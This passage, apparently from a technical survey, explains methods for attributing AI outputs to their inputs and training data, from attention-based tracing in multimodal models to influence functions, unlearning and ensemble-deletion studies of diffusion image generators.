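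Other results for video are weaker still. When Yan and colleagues hid only 10% of each video, OmniTrace had half the effect of leave-one-out, and about 60% of the effect for single sentences. People had marked the second that OmniTrace ranked highest as evidence in 23% of cases, compared with 21.5% for a random second. OmniTrace can find roughly the right part of a clip but not the exact moment. The test videos also had no sound, so these results don't show whether OmniTrace would separate the ferry's captions from its voiceover.

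Yan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Omni-30B, a larger and newer model, but did not report a leave-one-out comparison for it. The extra fall was 0.033 for video, 0.112 for audio and 0.316 for documents, so OmniTrace still found units that mattered.

The same test can check a model's own citations. When Yan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to cite its sources, it gave at least one valid citation in 82% of its answers about documents, 38% of those about audio and 31% of those about video. Hiding the audio it cited had about a third of the effect of hiding the same amount of audio chosen by OmniTrace. Of the 120 audio answers that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions. Asking for citations also reduced the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%.

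MiniCPM-o 4.5 did better. The video seconds and document quotes it cited mattered more than those OmniTrace chose, but its audio citations mattered less. So a user can't assume that citations are unreliable in general, or that a model that cites documents well will also cite audio well.

### Does attention show what the model used?

An attention weight shows how much the model drew on a position, but not how the information there affected the answer. In Yan and colleagues' results for documents, larger quotes tended to receive more attention, with a rank correlation of 0.51 between a quote's score and its number of tokens. The correlation between number of tokens and the effect measured by leave-one-out was only 0.09. Part of a large image's score may therefore reflect its size.

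The choice of heads also matters. Yan and colleagues made a second version of OmniTrace that learns a separate weight for each head from the results of random removals. This raised the share of the leave-one-out effect on MiniCPM-o's document questions from 23% to 96%. Most of the useful heads in that model were outside the last third of the layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, about half of the learned weights were negative, so more attention from those heads predicted a smaller effect, other things being equal.

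The hiding test supports using attention. For all three models and input types, hiding the units that OmniTrace ranked highest reduced the answer's probability more than hiding random ones. Hiding the units it chose for one sentence also affected that sentence more than the rest of the answer, so OmniTrace was not just picking the most conspicuous parts of the file. Attention is therefore a useful first guide to what a model used, but an engineer would need to check it by hiding units on each new model.

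The hiding test has limits too. Because the answer stays fixed, a fall in its probability does not mean the model would have answered differently. If the probability of "nine" dropped from 99% to 90%, the model would almost always still write "nine". The choice of replacement can also distort the result. Replacing a text passage with copies of an average embedding reduced the log-probability by 1.70 per token, whichever passage it was, while blank tokens reduced it by 0.03, so Yan and colleagues used blank tokens.

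The parts of a file that a person would point to are not always the parts that the model relies on, so agreement with people is not a good substitute for the hiding test. Leave-one-out, which measures a model's dependence directly, matched the human-marked evidence less well than OmniTrace did, scoring 0.72 against 0.83 on documents and 0.55 against 0.64 on video.

OmniTrace also needs the attention weights, which companies do not provide when they offer a model only as an online service. Yan and colleagues have no results for OpenAI's GPT-6 models, for example.

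### When the model's own words become inputs

Each word a language model generates depends partly on the words it has already generated. Suppose the model answers the ferry owner, "The caption says nine. So the first boat leaves at nine." The second "nine" may depend mostly on the first "nine", which came from the caption.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much attribution goes to words the model has already written. The experiment used 120 short questions, a text model and Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates each token's contribution from how sensitive the output is to it. On average, 29% of the attribution went to the model's earlier words and 25% to the question. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. The question had also shaped the earlier words, and Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for overlooking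 this and concluding that the question hardly mattered.

OmniTrace never lists the model's own words as a source, but it counts only the attention that goes directly from a sentence to the user's files, so it could miss the caption's influence on the second "nine". The hiding test may also understate how much the later parts of an answer depend on the files, because the model can still copy from the first sentence of its answer when the caption is blacked out.

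Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, deal with this by tracing influence through the intermediate words. Suppose the second "nine" takes 0.1 of its influence directly from the caption and 0.6 from the first "nine", which took 0.7 of its own influence from the caption. The caption's total influence is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.52, about five times its direct share. For a whole answer, they put the direct shares into a matrix A and add up every possible path:

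total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and each higher power of A adds paths with one more step. The calculation improved the attribution scores of existing methods by up to 40% on average in tests with text models. It treats influence as passing along in fixed proportions and ignores cases where one word makes another less likely. Walker and Ewetz present it as a simplified picture of the model, not a description of its inner workings.

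In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method, VTrace, to questions about images. In one example, the important evidence was an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Among the image's 176 patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct influence alone, 51st by the strongest single path, and 2nd by the sum of all paths.

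Yuan and colleagues tested such rankings more widely by restoring a prompt's hidden tokens in ranked order and measuring how quickly the original answer became probable again. Across six sets of visual questions, VTrace scored 0.610 when it counted all paths and 0.470 when it counted only direct influence. Higher scores mean faster recovery. The tests covered images and text but not audio or video, where indirect influence may be just as important.

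## Estimating which training pictures shaped a generated image

A leave-one-out test on training data requires retraining the model, but with text, an investigator who has the data can start by searching it for the words the model generated, which takes much less computation.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is such a lookup for OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are openly available and contain 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Liu and colleagues sorted every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. The software finds where a passage from the model's answer would fall in this order, and one of the two neighbouring entries must contain the longest match. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. The search took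 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused or supports the answer. Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on stretches of 7 tokens, but in stretches longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke up the match and the true source no longer ranked first.

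Even a close copy of a training photograph differs from it slightly in most pixels, so researchers can't rely on exact matches to find which training pictures shaped a generated image. They have to estimate influence instead, and they need a way to check their estimates.

### Attribution by Customization

Nobody knew which training pictures had shaped a given image from a large generator. For *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Wang, Efros and colleagues therefore made images with a source they knew. They continued training Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, on an added "exemplar", which was either a single photograph of an object, such as an acorn squash, or a handful of works in one style, such as paintings by Alfred Sisley. This tuning tied the exemplar to a made-up word, and prompts containing that word produced new pictures of the squash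 or new scenes in Sisley's manner. Each tuning run took about six minutes. The team made more than 18,000 tuned models and over 4 million pictures, all influenced by a known exemplar.

To score a method, the researchers hid the exemplars among a million random pictures from LAION, the collection of captioned web images behind Stable Diffusion, and had the method rank all the pictures by likely influence on a given output. Their main measure, Recall@10, is the share of exemplars that appear in the top ten. If a model was tuned on seven paintings and two of them rank in the top ten, the score is 2/7, or 0.29. Random guessing scores 0.00001. A second measure, mean average precision, uses the whole ranking.

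Wang and colleagues compared similarity searches that used different embeddings. Without adjustment, these scored between 0.19 and 0.55 on objects and between 0.17 and 0.23 on styles. An embedding designed to detect copies did worse than general-purpose ones such as DINO and CLIP, and so did one designed to recognise artistic style, even on the style models. Training a small extra layer on pairs of exemplars and outputs improved the scores for both objects and styles. Wang and colleagues also converted the similarities into percentages that estimate how likely each picture is to be the exemplar, so 34% does not mean that a photograph supplied a third of the output.

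The main objection is that tuning a model on one picture is unlike pretraining. The model sees the same picture repeatedly, at the end of training, with a word reserved for it, whereas in pretraining the picture is one of a vast number, many of them similar to it. The benchmark also treats the exemplar as the only right answer, although the rest of LAION shaped the output too. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this and tuned further models on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated photographs at a time. With up to 100 photographs, the embeddings that did well on the original benchmark also did well here, with correlations of at least 0.79. At 1,000, the correlation fell to 0.10.

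A year later, much of the same team tested the adjusted embeddings on a model's ordinary training data. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) removed the pictures that each embedding ranked highest and retrained the model. The pictures that the adjusted version of DINO ranked highest were no more influential than the original's, so training it to recognise exemplars had not made it better at finding influential pretraining pictures. The team still kept the benchmark as a second test because they knew of no other practical one for generators too large to retrain.

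### Similarity search

A similarity search computes an embedding for every training picture once and stores it. When someone asks about a generated picture, the software computes its embedding too and ranks the training pictures by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Searching 100,000 training pictures takes about a hundredth of a second.

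A user cannot tell from embeddings why two pictures match. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with written descriptions. A multimodal language model listed facts about each picture, such as a garment's shape, material and pattern, using a fixed vocabulary from fashion research. The software then counted the facts that a generated picture shared with each training picture. The language model listed an average of 7.9 facts per picture when its instructions included the vocabulary, and 3.4 when they did not. A designer can read and dispute the list of facts, but counting shared facts still measures only how similar the pictures are.

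### Influence functions and TRAK

Influence functions estimate what would happen if the developer removed one training picture, without retraining. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, give the score of training picture *n* for a generated picture *x* as:

score of *n* = ∇F(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x_n)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. L(x_n) is the model's error on training picture *n*, and its gradient, ∇L(x_n), gives the rate at which that error changes with each parameter. At the end of training, the gradients of all the pictures roughly cancel out. Without picture *n*, they would no longer do so, and the parameters would shift to different values. The Hessian, H, describes how the total error curves for every pair of parameters, and multiplying ∇L(x_n) by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives the direction and size of the shift.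 F(x) is the behaviour being studied, usually the model's error on the generated picture, and multiplying the shift by ∇F(x)ᵀ gives the resulting change in F.

A positive score means that removing picture *n* would raise the error on the generated picture. Suppose a model has one parameter, ∇F(x) is 2, H is 6 and ∇L(x_n) is 3. The score is 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. The estimated change in the error is the score divided by the number of training pictures, so with 100,000 pictures it would be 0.00001.

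The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error surface. Large networks have far more irregular surfaces, and inverting H for them is numerically unstable. H is also very large, with 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 100 million parameters.

*TRAK* (2023) introduced a way to shrink the problem. The software computes the gradient for each training picture and multiplies it by a random matrix, which compresses millions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving how the gradients line up with one another. For diffusion models the score becomes:

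score of *n* = φ(x)ᵀ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φ(x_n)

Here φ(x) is the compressed gradient for the generated picture, φ(x_n) is the one for training picture *n*, and Φ is a table of the compressed gradients of all training pictures. The small matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces H. The software can average the scores from several models to reduce the effect of chance in training. TRAK was developed for classifiers and, in the paper that introduced it, was also used to trace facts in a language model.

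Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, applied TRAK to single steps of the diffusion process instead of to the finished picture. They stopped the process at various points and let the model complete the picture many times from each. In one case, most completions became recognisable as a horse between steps 650 and 500, counting down towards the finished picture. Horses began to appear among the most helpful training pictures at around step 575. After about step 500 they also appeared among the pictures with the most negative influence, so a training picture can look very like the output and still have steered the model away from it.

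A diffusion model's error is the difference between the noise it predicts and the noise that was actually added. When Zheng and colleagues computed the gradients, they replaced this error with the size of the predicted noise, which does not depend on whether the prediction was right. They had no theoretical justification for the new version of the method, called D-TRAK, but it was more accurate.

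The linear datamodeling score measures how accurate an attribution method is. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, and for each subset they add up the attribution scores of the pictures in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the models' actual errors. On generated pictures from a model trained on a small set of thumbnails, D-TRAK scored 0.24 using a choice that nobody can explain, while the choice that follows from the theory scored 0.15. Even D-TRAK's predictions were only loosely related to the retrained models' errors.

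### Unlearning the generated picture

A developer could estimate the influence of a training picture by making the finished model forget it and seeing whether the generated picture suffers. That would take a separate run for every training picture. In their 2024 paper Wang and colleagues reversed the procedure. They made the model forget the generated picture, as if it had been in the training set, and looked for the training pictures that suffered:

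θ′ = θ + (α/N) · G⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

score of *n* = L(x_n; θ′) − L(x_n; θ)

In the first line, θ and θ′ are the model's parameters before and after unlearning. The gradient ∇L(x) points in the direction that makes the model worse at the generated picture, α sets the size of the step, and N is the number of training pictures. G, the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much the rest of the model's knowledge depends on each parameter, so multiplying by G⁻¹ keeps the important parameters nearly unchanged. The second line is the rise in the model's error on training picture *n*.

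The reversal works because exchanging the two pictures does not change the product in the influence-function formula. For a small step, the score is approximately (α/N) · ∇L(x_n)ᵀ · G⁻¹ · ∇L(x), which is that formula with the pictures exchanged and G in place of H. With the reversal, one unlearning run is enough to score all the training pictures, although the software still has to compute the error on each of them.

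Without the protection that G provides, the model also forgot unrelated things, and the pictures the method chose were no more influential than random ones. Wang and colleagues could also limit the unlearning to part of a picture. For a generated scene with a motorcycle and a stop sign, they unlearned each object separately and found different training pictures for each.

### The bias from noise levels

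During training, software adds a different amount of noise to a picture each time it is used. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the size of the gradient depends heavily on the noise level, which distorts any score that multiplies gradients. Suppose the generated picture's gradient has size 1. Training picture A's gradient also has size 1 and lines up well with it, with a cosine of 0.9. Training picture B's gradient lines up badly, with a cosine of 0.2, but has size 10 because B happened to be used at a noise level that produces large gradients. A then scores 0.9 and B scores 2. B would also get a high score for many other outputs, whatever they showed.

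That paper corrects for this by dividing out the size of the gradients, which leaves 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B. The correction made the attributions more than 60% more specific to the picture in question. Without it, a payment scheme would keep paying the same few contributors because of chance events in training.

### Removing the top-ranked pictures and retraining

The most direct check on an estimator is to remove the training pictures it ranks highest, retrain the model and test whether the model can still make the generated picture. Researchers remove hundreds or thousands of pictures at once because the effect of removing one is usually too small to measure.

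Researchers can test a model retrained without certain training pictures in two ways. They can measure its error on the original output, or they can generate the picture again from the same prompt and starting noise. The second test works because separately trained diffusion models tend to turn the same noise into nearly the same picture. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that this holds even after 40% of the training data is removed at random. If removing a small, chosen group changes the picture a great deal, that group must have influenced the original.

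In 2025, Wang and colleagues measured the gap between likeness and influence. They also tested other methods, removing up to 4,000 of the 100,000 training photographs at a time. The table shows how much the error rose after they removed 4,000 and what resources each method requires.

| Method | Rise in error | Time per generated picture | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.00347 | none | none |
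| TRAK | 0.00705 | 3.8 minutes | 290 GB |
| Similarity search with DINO | 0.00806 | 0.012 seconds | 354 MB |
| Fast attribution (2025) | 0.00935 | 0.019 seconds | 354 MB |
| D-TRAK | 0.00959 | 47 seconds | 30 GB |
| Unlearning (2024) | 0.00978 | 2.3 hours | 438 MB |
| Unlearning with a better estimate of G | 0.01070 | 2.3 hours | 1.9 GB |

The generator needs 21.5 seconds to make a picture, and the photographs take up 19 GB. Unlearning is the most accurate method by this measure, but it takes almost 400 times as long as making the picture. When Wang and colleagues instead compared the pixels of the original and regenerated pictures, D-TRAK did slightly better than unlearning.

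Removal tests show that a group of training pictures mattered, but not how much each picture in the group contributed.

### Faster and more accurate methods

Fast attribution, the 2025 method in the table, is a similarity search that approximates unlearning. Wang and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures and used the slower unlearning method to rank the 10,000 training photographs most similar to each. They trained an embedding to reproduce these 50 million ranks. A search with this embedding takes a fiftieth of a second and keeps about four fifths of unlearning's advantage over random choice. Image services charge roughly 5 to 10 cents per picture, so a method has to be about this fast before a company could run it on every output.

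The embedding learns only the order of the photographs, so it doesn't show whether the first mattered a hundred times more than the tenth or only slightly more. A royalty scheme would need that information. The embedding also inherits any mistakes of the method it imitates.

Zhao and colleagues took a different route with their comparison of small patches, which needs no access to the model. It rests on a mathematical fact about diffusion. The best possible noise predictor for a finite set of pictures has an exact formula, in which each training picture has a weight that depends on its distance from the noisy picture. They used the same weight for patches:

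weight of *u* = exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t · u‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ_t)) / (the sum of the same expression over all training patches)

Here x_t is a patch of the generated picture with noise added, *u* is a patch from a training picture, and ᾱ_t is the noise setting from the diffusion formula. Closer patches get more weight, and at low noise the closest ones get nearly all of it. On generated faces the method had a linear datamodeling score of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for D-TRAK and 0.03 for similarity search with CLIP. When Zhao and colleagues removed the 1,000 faces the method ranked highest and retrained the model, the pixels of the regenerated pictures changed slightly more than when they removed D-TRAK's choices instead. The pictures were only 64 pixels wide, and the calculation covers every patch of every training picture.

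Serrà and colleagues, who work at Sony, returned to unlearning in 2026 with a method called MUCS. While the model forgets the generated picture, it goes on training on ordinary pictures, which protects the rest of its knowledge. The process stops when the error on the generated picture is nearly as high as an untrained network's. The score then compares the error before unlearning, L₁, with the error afterwards, L₂:

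score of *n* = average of (L₂ − L₁) / (L₂ + L₁)

A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.09, so pictures that were always difficult for the model do not dominate the ranking. The software uses the same noise samples for every measurement. This was the most important detail, because accuracy fell by 19% when the noise varied.

Serrà and colleagues tested the methods on three sets of pictures. For 20 generated pictures at a time, they removed the 2% of training pictures that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. The scores below give the probability that a generated picture changed more after this removal than after a random one, averaged over four measures of similarity. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

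| Method | CIFAR10 (small photographs) | ArtBench10 (artworks) | COCO (captioned photographs) | Minutes per picture, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search with DINO | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.2 |
| D-TRAK | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 101 |
| DAS, a later influence method | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 114 |
| Unlearning (2024) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 88 |
| MUCS | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 57 |

MUCS did best on all three sets, though its margin was narrower on COCO. There, plain similarity search did as well as the influence methods in a tiny fraction of the computing time. Combining MUCS's rankings with similarity rankings raised its COCO score to 0.80 but lowered its scores on the other two sets. D-TRAK takes far longer here than in the earlier table. The two teams used different generators, settings and hardware, so the times are comparable only within each table.

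In tests by Serrà and colleagues, the 2024 unlearning method did hardly better than chance, although it had been among the best in its creators' own tests. Serrà and colleagues used their own version of the method on a different type of diffusion model, and they suggest that its settings are hard to get right. The method seems to have failed because it kept choosing many of the same training pictures whatever the output was. For any two generated pictures, its lists of influential training pictures overlapped by 26% to 40%, whereas random lists would overlap by 2%. A method that works on one generator may therefore fail on another, so a company that adopted such a method would have to repeat the removal test on its own model.

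Even good methods disagree about which pictures mattered. On ArtBench10, the lists from MUCS and D-TRAK shared 36% of their pictures, and those from D-TRAK and DINO shared only 10%. The methods in each pair could both be right. If a generated seascape draws on hundreds of similar paintings, removing any large share of them could change it. But payment schemes based on two such methods would send most of the money to different artists.

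### How far the methods reach

Wang and colleagues tried fast attribution on Stable Diffusion, the largest generator they tested. Retraining it was impractical, as was running unlearning on all 400 million LAION pictures they were searching, so they chose 100,000 candidates for each output and checked whether the fast method could predict how unlearning would rank them. It predicted the ranking well only when it compared captions as well as pictures, whereas pictures had mattered more on the smaller model. Captions may carry more of the influence in a large generator, or unlearning may be less reliable at that scale, and only retraining could determine which explanation is right.

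The generators in these removal tests had learned from pictures alone, or from pictures with labels or captions. None of the tests involved retraining a jointly trained model such as GPT-4o. Aivalis and colleagues removed training data only from a small generator of fashion pictures. For large generators, they compared descriptions of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio, with descriptions of the studio's films. A researcher could do the same with the outputs of a jointly trained model, without access to the model, but would learn only how alike the pictures are.

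The influence-function formula could in principle work for a jointly trained model, because every training item, whether a photograph of a heron or an encyclopedia article about herons, has a gradient with respect to the shared parameters. But the scores for articles and photographs might not be comparable. If articles tend to produce larger gradients, they would look influential for every output, much as pictures do at certain noise levels. Checking the scores would require retraining the whole model without the articles, and for a model like GPT-4o only the developer has the data to do that.

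## The MIT experiment: deleting training data and regenerating the image

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied the effect of deleting one training item at a time, rather than hundreds of pictures at once. They worked out what the model would have produced in place of a generated image without each item in its training set. Some of these versions differed clearly from the original when the training set was small, but with large training sets they were often nearly identical to it, even when the deleted item was an artist's entire output.

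### A model with removable parts

Dai and Gifford of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) avoided retraining by building a diffusion ensemble, a group of separate diffusion models called components. Each component learns from a different selection of the pictures. At every step of generation, each component predicts the noise in the image, and the software uses the average prediction.

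To delete a picture, Dai and Gifford switch off every component that trained on it. They then generate the image again with the same prompt and random noise. The remaining components never trained on the picture, so switching off the others removes its influence exactly, whereas influence scores only estimate the effect of removal.

Dai and Gifford give each picture a unique codeword so that switching off components to delete one picture does not accidentally delete others. The codeword is a string of 0s and 1s with one digit for each component, and a 1 means that the component trains on the picture. Every codeword has the same number of 1s. With two 1s per codeword, four components are enough for six pictures.

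| Picture | Codeword | Components that train on it | Components left after its deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1100 | A, B | C, D |
| 2 | 1010 | A, C | B, D |
| 3 | 1001 | A, D | B, C |
| 4 | 0110 | B, C | A, D |
| 5 | 0101 | B, D | A, C |
| 6 | 0011 | C, D | A, B |

Deleting picture 1 means switching off A and B. The other five pictures still have an influence, because C trained on pictures 2, 4 and 6, and D trained on 3, 5 and 6. Under this scheme, deleting one picture never deletes another. That would require switching off all of the other picture's components, and since every picture has the same number of components, the two would then have the same codeword, which the scheme forbids. If only A had trained on picture 2 (codeword 1000), deleting picture 1 would delete picture 2 as well.

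With *n* components and 1s in half the positions, the number of available codewords is:

n! / ((n/2)!)² ≈ 2ⁿ / √(πn/2)

Each extra component nearly doubles the number of pictures the method can handle. Ten components are enough for 252 pictures, 20 for 184,756 and 33 for more than a billion. The number of components therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of pictures, while ordinary leave-one-out tests need a new model for every picture. Generating all the versions still takes time. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, an earlier version of the study, Dai and Gifford (2024) needed a few days to generate the largest sets of 50,000 versions.

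Most of the ensembles in the 2024 version had 22 components, and each picture was used to train about half of them. Deleting one picture therefore switched off about half the ensemble, which could change the image by itself. Dai and Gifford (2023) had the same problem in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, where they used a small ensemble that drew seven kinds of handwritten digit. When they deleted all the training examples of the digit in an image, the new version showed a different digit 93% of the time. When they deleted a different digit's examples, the digit in the image still changed 43% of the time, and they could not tell how much of that came from having fewer components left.

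Deletion was also less complete for some of the ensembles that generated faces and artworks. These ensembles used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them. The autoencoder was trained on a huge collection that may have included the ensembles' own training pictures, and switching off an ensemble's components does not remove those pictures' influence on the autoencoder. For some of the face ensembles, Dai and Gifford trained their own autoencoder on separate photographs.

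For comparison, Dai and Gifford trained 24 ordinary diffusion models on the same data as the ensembles in the 2026 study. The ensembles' images were similar in quality, but blurrier when the training set was small.

### How the effect of one deletion shrinks

Dai and Gifford call the largest change that any single deletion causes the counterfactual radius:

radius of y = the largest value of d(y, y_i) over all units *i*

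Here y is the generated image, y_i is the version regenerated without unit *i*, and d measures how different two images are. A unit can be one picture, all the pictures of one person, or all the works of one artist. If 999 deletions each change an image by 2 and one changes it by 60, the radius is 60, the largest change. A small radius means no single deletion changed the image much.

Dai and Gifford measured d by comparing pixels and also by comparing embeddings from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The embeddings are more sensitive to what an image shows. The 24 ensembles were trained on between 256 and 162,770 pictures from seven public collections: handwritten digits, clothing, two sets of small photographs, celebrity faces, faces from historical artworks, and art in general. They generated 25 to 100 images with each ensemble and averaged the images' radii.

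The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law:

average radius ≈ c · N^(−b)

N is the number of training pictures, and c and b are positive constants fitted to the data. This relation is a straight line on logarithmic scales. It accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles when Dai and Gifford compared pixels and 59% when they compared embeddings. They call the decline attribution decay. The decline is more striking because a larger training set usually also has more units to delete, which gives the maximum more chances to be high.

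Sixteen ensembles used single pictures as units, six used people and two used artists. In each group, the radii were smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest, and chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 10,000 times. The evidence is weakest for artists, where one ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks showing faces and the other on 50,000 artworks of many kinds, so the subject matter changed along with the amount of data.

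Dai and Gifford also tested several other explanations for the decline. The radii fell in every test.

| Possible objection | Test | Training pictures, smallest and largest set |
|---|---|---|
| One picture is a smaller share of a larger set | Divide the digits into 96 units and delete one unit at a time | 256 and 8,192 |
| The model processes each picture more often when the set is small | Train for the same number of passes through the data | 10,627 and 162,770 |
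| Models that follow prompts may behave differently | Generate faces from text prompts | 712 and 162,770 |
| Switching off components may itself cause the decline | Retrain ordinary models without each picture | 256 and 1,024 |

In the test with 96 units, each unit contained about three digits in the smallest set and about 85 in the largest, but deleting the 85 changed the images less than deleting the three.

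The retraining test took 1,282 separate models, one for each of the 1,280 deletions and one for each of the two full sets. It was necessary because components that learn from more data probably agree more closely, so switching off half of them would change an image less, whatever picture was missing. The decline also appeared without an ensemble, so closer agreement can't be the whole explanation, at least for small sets of digits. The test showed only that switching off components and retraining produce the same trend. Kaptur's photo-licensing commentary, *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, goes further and treats the test as confirmation that the two methods give the same answer.

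In the 2024 version, Dai and Gifford compared the methods more directly on sets of 384 pictures. They checked whether the eight pictures with the largest effect on an output included any of the eight that looked most like it. There was an overlap for 272 of 1,024 outputs with the ensemble and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Despite the similar counts, the two methods could have picked different pictures.

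A radius of exactly zero is almost impossible when pixels can take any value, because tiny accidental differences always remain. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were either black or white. Of the 3,731 images it generated, 14 had a radius of zero, meaning that deleting any one unit left every pixel the same. Each deletion also removed a smaller part of this ensemble than of the others. According to the 2024 version, it had 20 components and 190 units of about 316 digits each, and each component trained on a tenth of the data. A deletion therefore left about 18 components running, which made an identical result more likely.

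### False attributions by similarity search

A strong resemblance between a generated image and a training picture is weak evidence that the picture influenced the image if the model would have generated almost the same image without it. Dai and Gifford used this reasoning to test similarity search. They found the training picture closest to a generated image, deleted the unit it belonged to, generated the image again and repeated the search with the deleted picture still among the candidates. If the search returned the same unit, they counted the attribution as false, because the ensemble had produced the resemblance without that unit.

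The search can also change its answer for unrelated reasons, such as the loss of half the components. To allow for this, they repeated the test with a randomly chosen unit:

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

Here p₁ is how often the answer stays the same after the unit it named is deleted, and p₂ is how often it stays the same after a random deletion. If the answer stays the same in 60 of 100 deletions of the named unit and 80 of 100 random deletions, the rate is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. The formula assumes that the unrelated changes are equally common for true and false attributions.

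In one example, an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated an image whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Deleting Campin's works changed the image considerably. The ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated an image whose closest match was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, and deleting all of Jones's works left the image almost unchanged.

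The false attribution rate rose with the size of the training set. Dai and Gifford confirmed this with two further series of 62 ensembles, one for digits and one for clothing. The rate rose almost without interruption in both, but at different speeds, so the number of training pictures alone is not enough to predict the error rate of a similarity search.

"False" here means only that the model could generate the image without that particular unit of training data. A similarity search may still find the right group of similar training images, as the removal tests by Wang and colleagues suggest, even if its top result made no difference by itself.

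### When each picture is dispensable but the group is not

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if deleting a picture doesn't change the output, the picture did not affect it. If this is true of every picture, he argues, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. The article goes further and describes the connection between the output and the training data as having disappeared.

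Suppose a training set contains 200 photographs of the same lighthouse, each taken by a different visitor, and the model needs at least 50 of them to learn the lighthouse's unusual spiral stripes. A user asks for a harbour at dusk, and the lighthouse appears in the picture. It would still appear if any one photograph were deleted, because 199 would remain, but it would disappear if all 200 were deleted, because no other picture in the set shows those stripes.

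Each of the 200 photographs has zero effect by the leave-one-out test, so their individual effects add up to zero. Removing all of them, however, removes the lighthouse from the picture. Dai's argument therefore supports the claim that no single photograph was necessary, but not that the photographs were not responsible.

Philosophers have long known that redundant causes are a problem for definitions of causation based on what would have happened without the cause. Dai and Gifford base their definition on one of the best-known of these, from David Lewis's 1973 paper "Causation". In their 2024 version, they list as a limitation that they did not test removing several sources together.

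The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can still divide credit in the lighthouse example. It credits each photograph with the average change it makes when added, taken over every possible order. Only the fiftieth photograph added makes a difference, and each of the 200 is equally likely to be fiftieth, so each receives 1/200 of the credit.

Dai accepts part of this point. He says in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) that a model of this kind would not exist if every artist's work were missing from its training data. He adds that a model trained without any of David Hockney's works might still produce something similar to his painting *A Bigger Splash* if its data included parodies or other indirect traces of the painting.

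Deleting an artist's files therefore does not necessarily remove the artist's influence. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggests that an image might still resemble a Picasso after all of Picasso's work is removed. The resemblance would probably come from imitations, or from photographs of his paintings that the dataset listed under someone else's name. Kaptur points out that deleting a file leaves other copies of the work in place.

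Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because a large training set repeats the features that matter to a model across many pictures, so other pictures can make up for a missing one. This explanation fits the lighthouse example. If it is right, removing duplicates, which developers usually do to reduce memorisation, could also make outputs easier to attribute. Attribution decay should also occur in other kinds of model, since the repetition is in the data. Dai and Gifford have not tested either prediction.

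### Attribution to groups

Dai and Gifford acknowledge that their study does not rule out attribution to groups of pictures. They note that the usual tests remove many influential pictures at once, which explains why attribution methods can succeed in those tests even though deleting a single picture shows no effect.

A group containing the whole training set would always be a correct but useless answer. Dai and Gifford leave open whether some smaller grouping would avoid attribution decay. Since the decay also appeared for people and artists, they expect any such grouping would need to be broader than one person's work.

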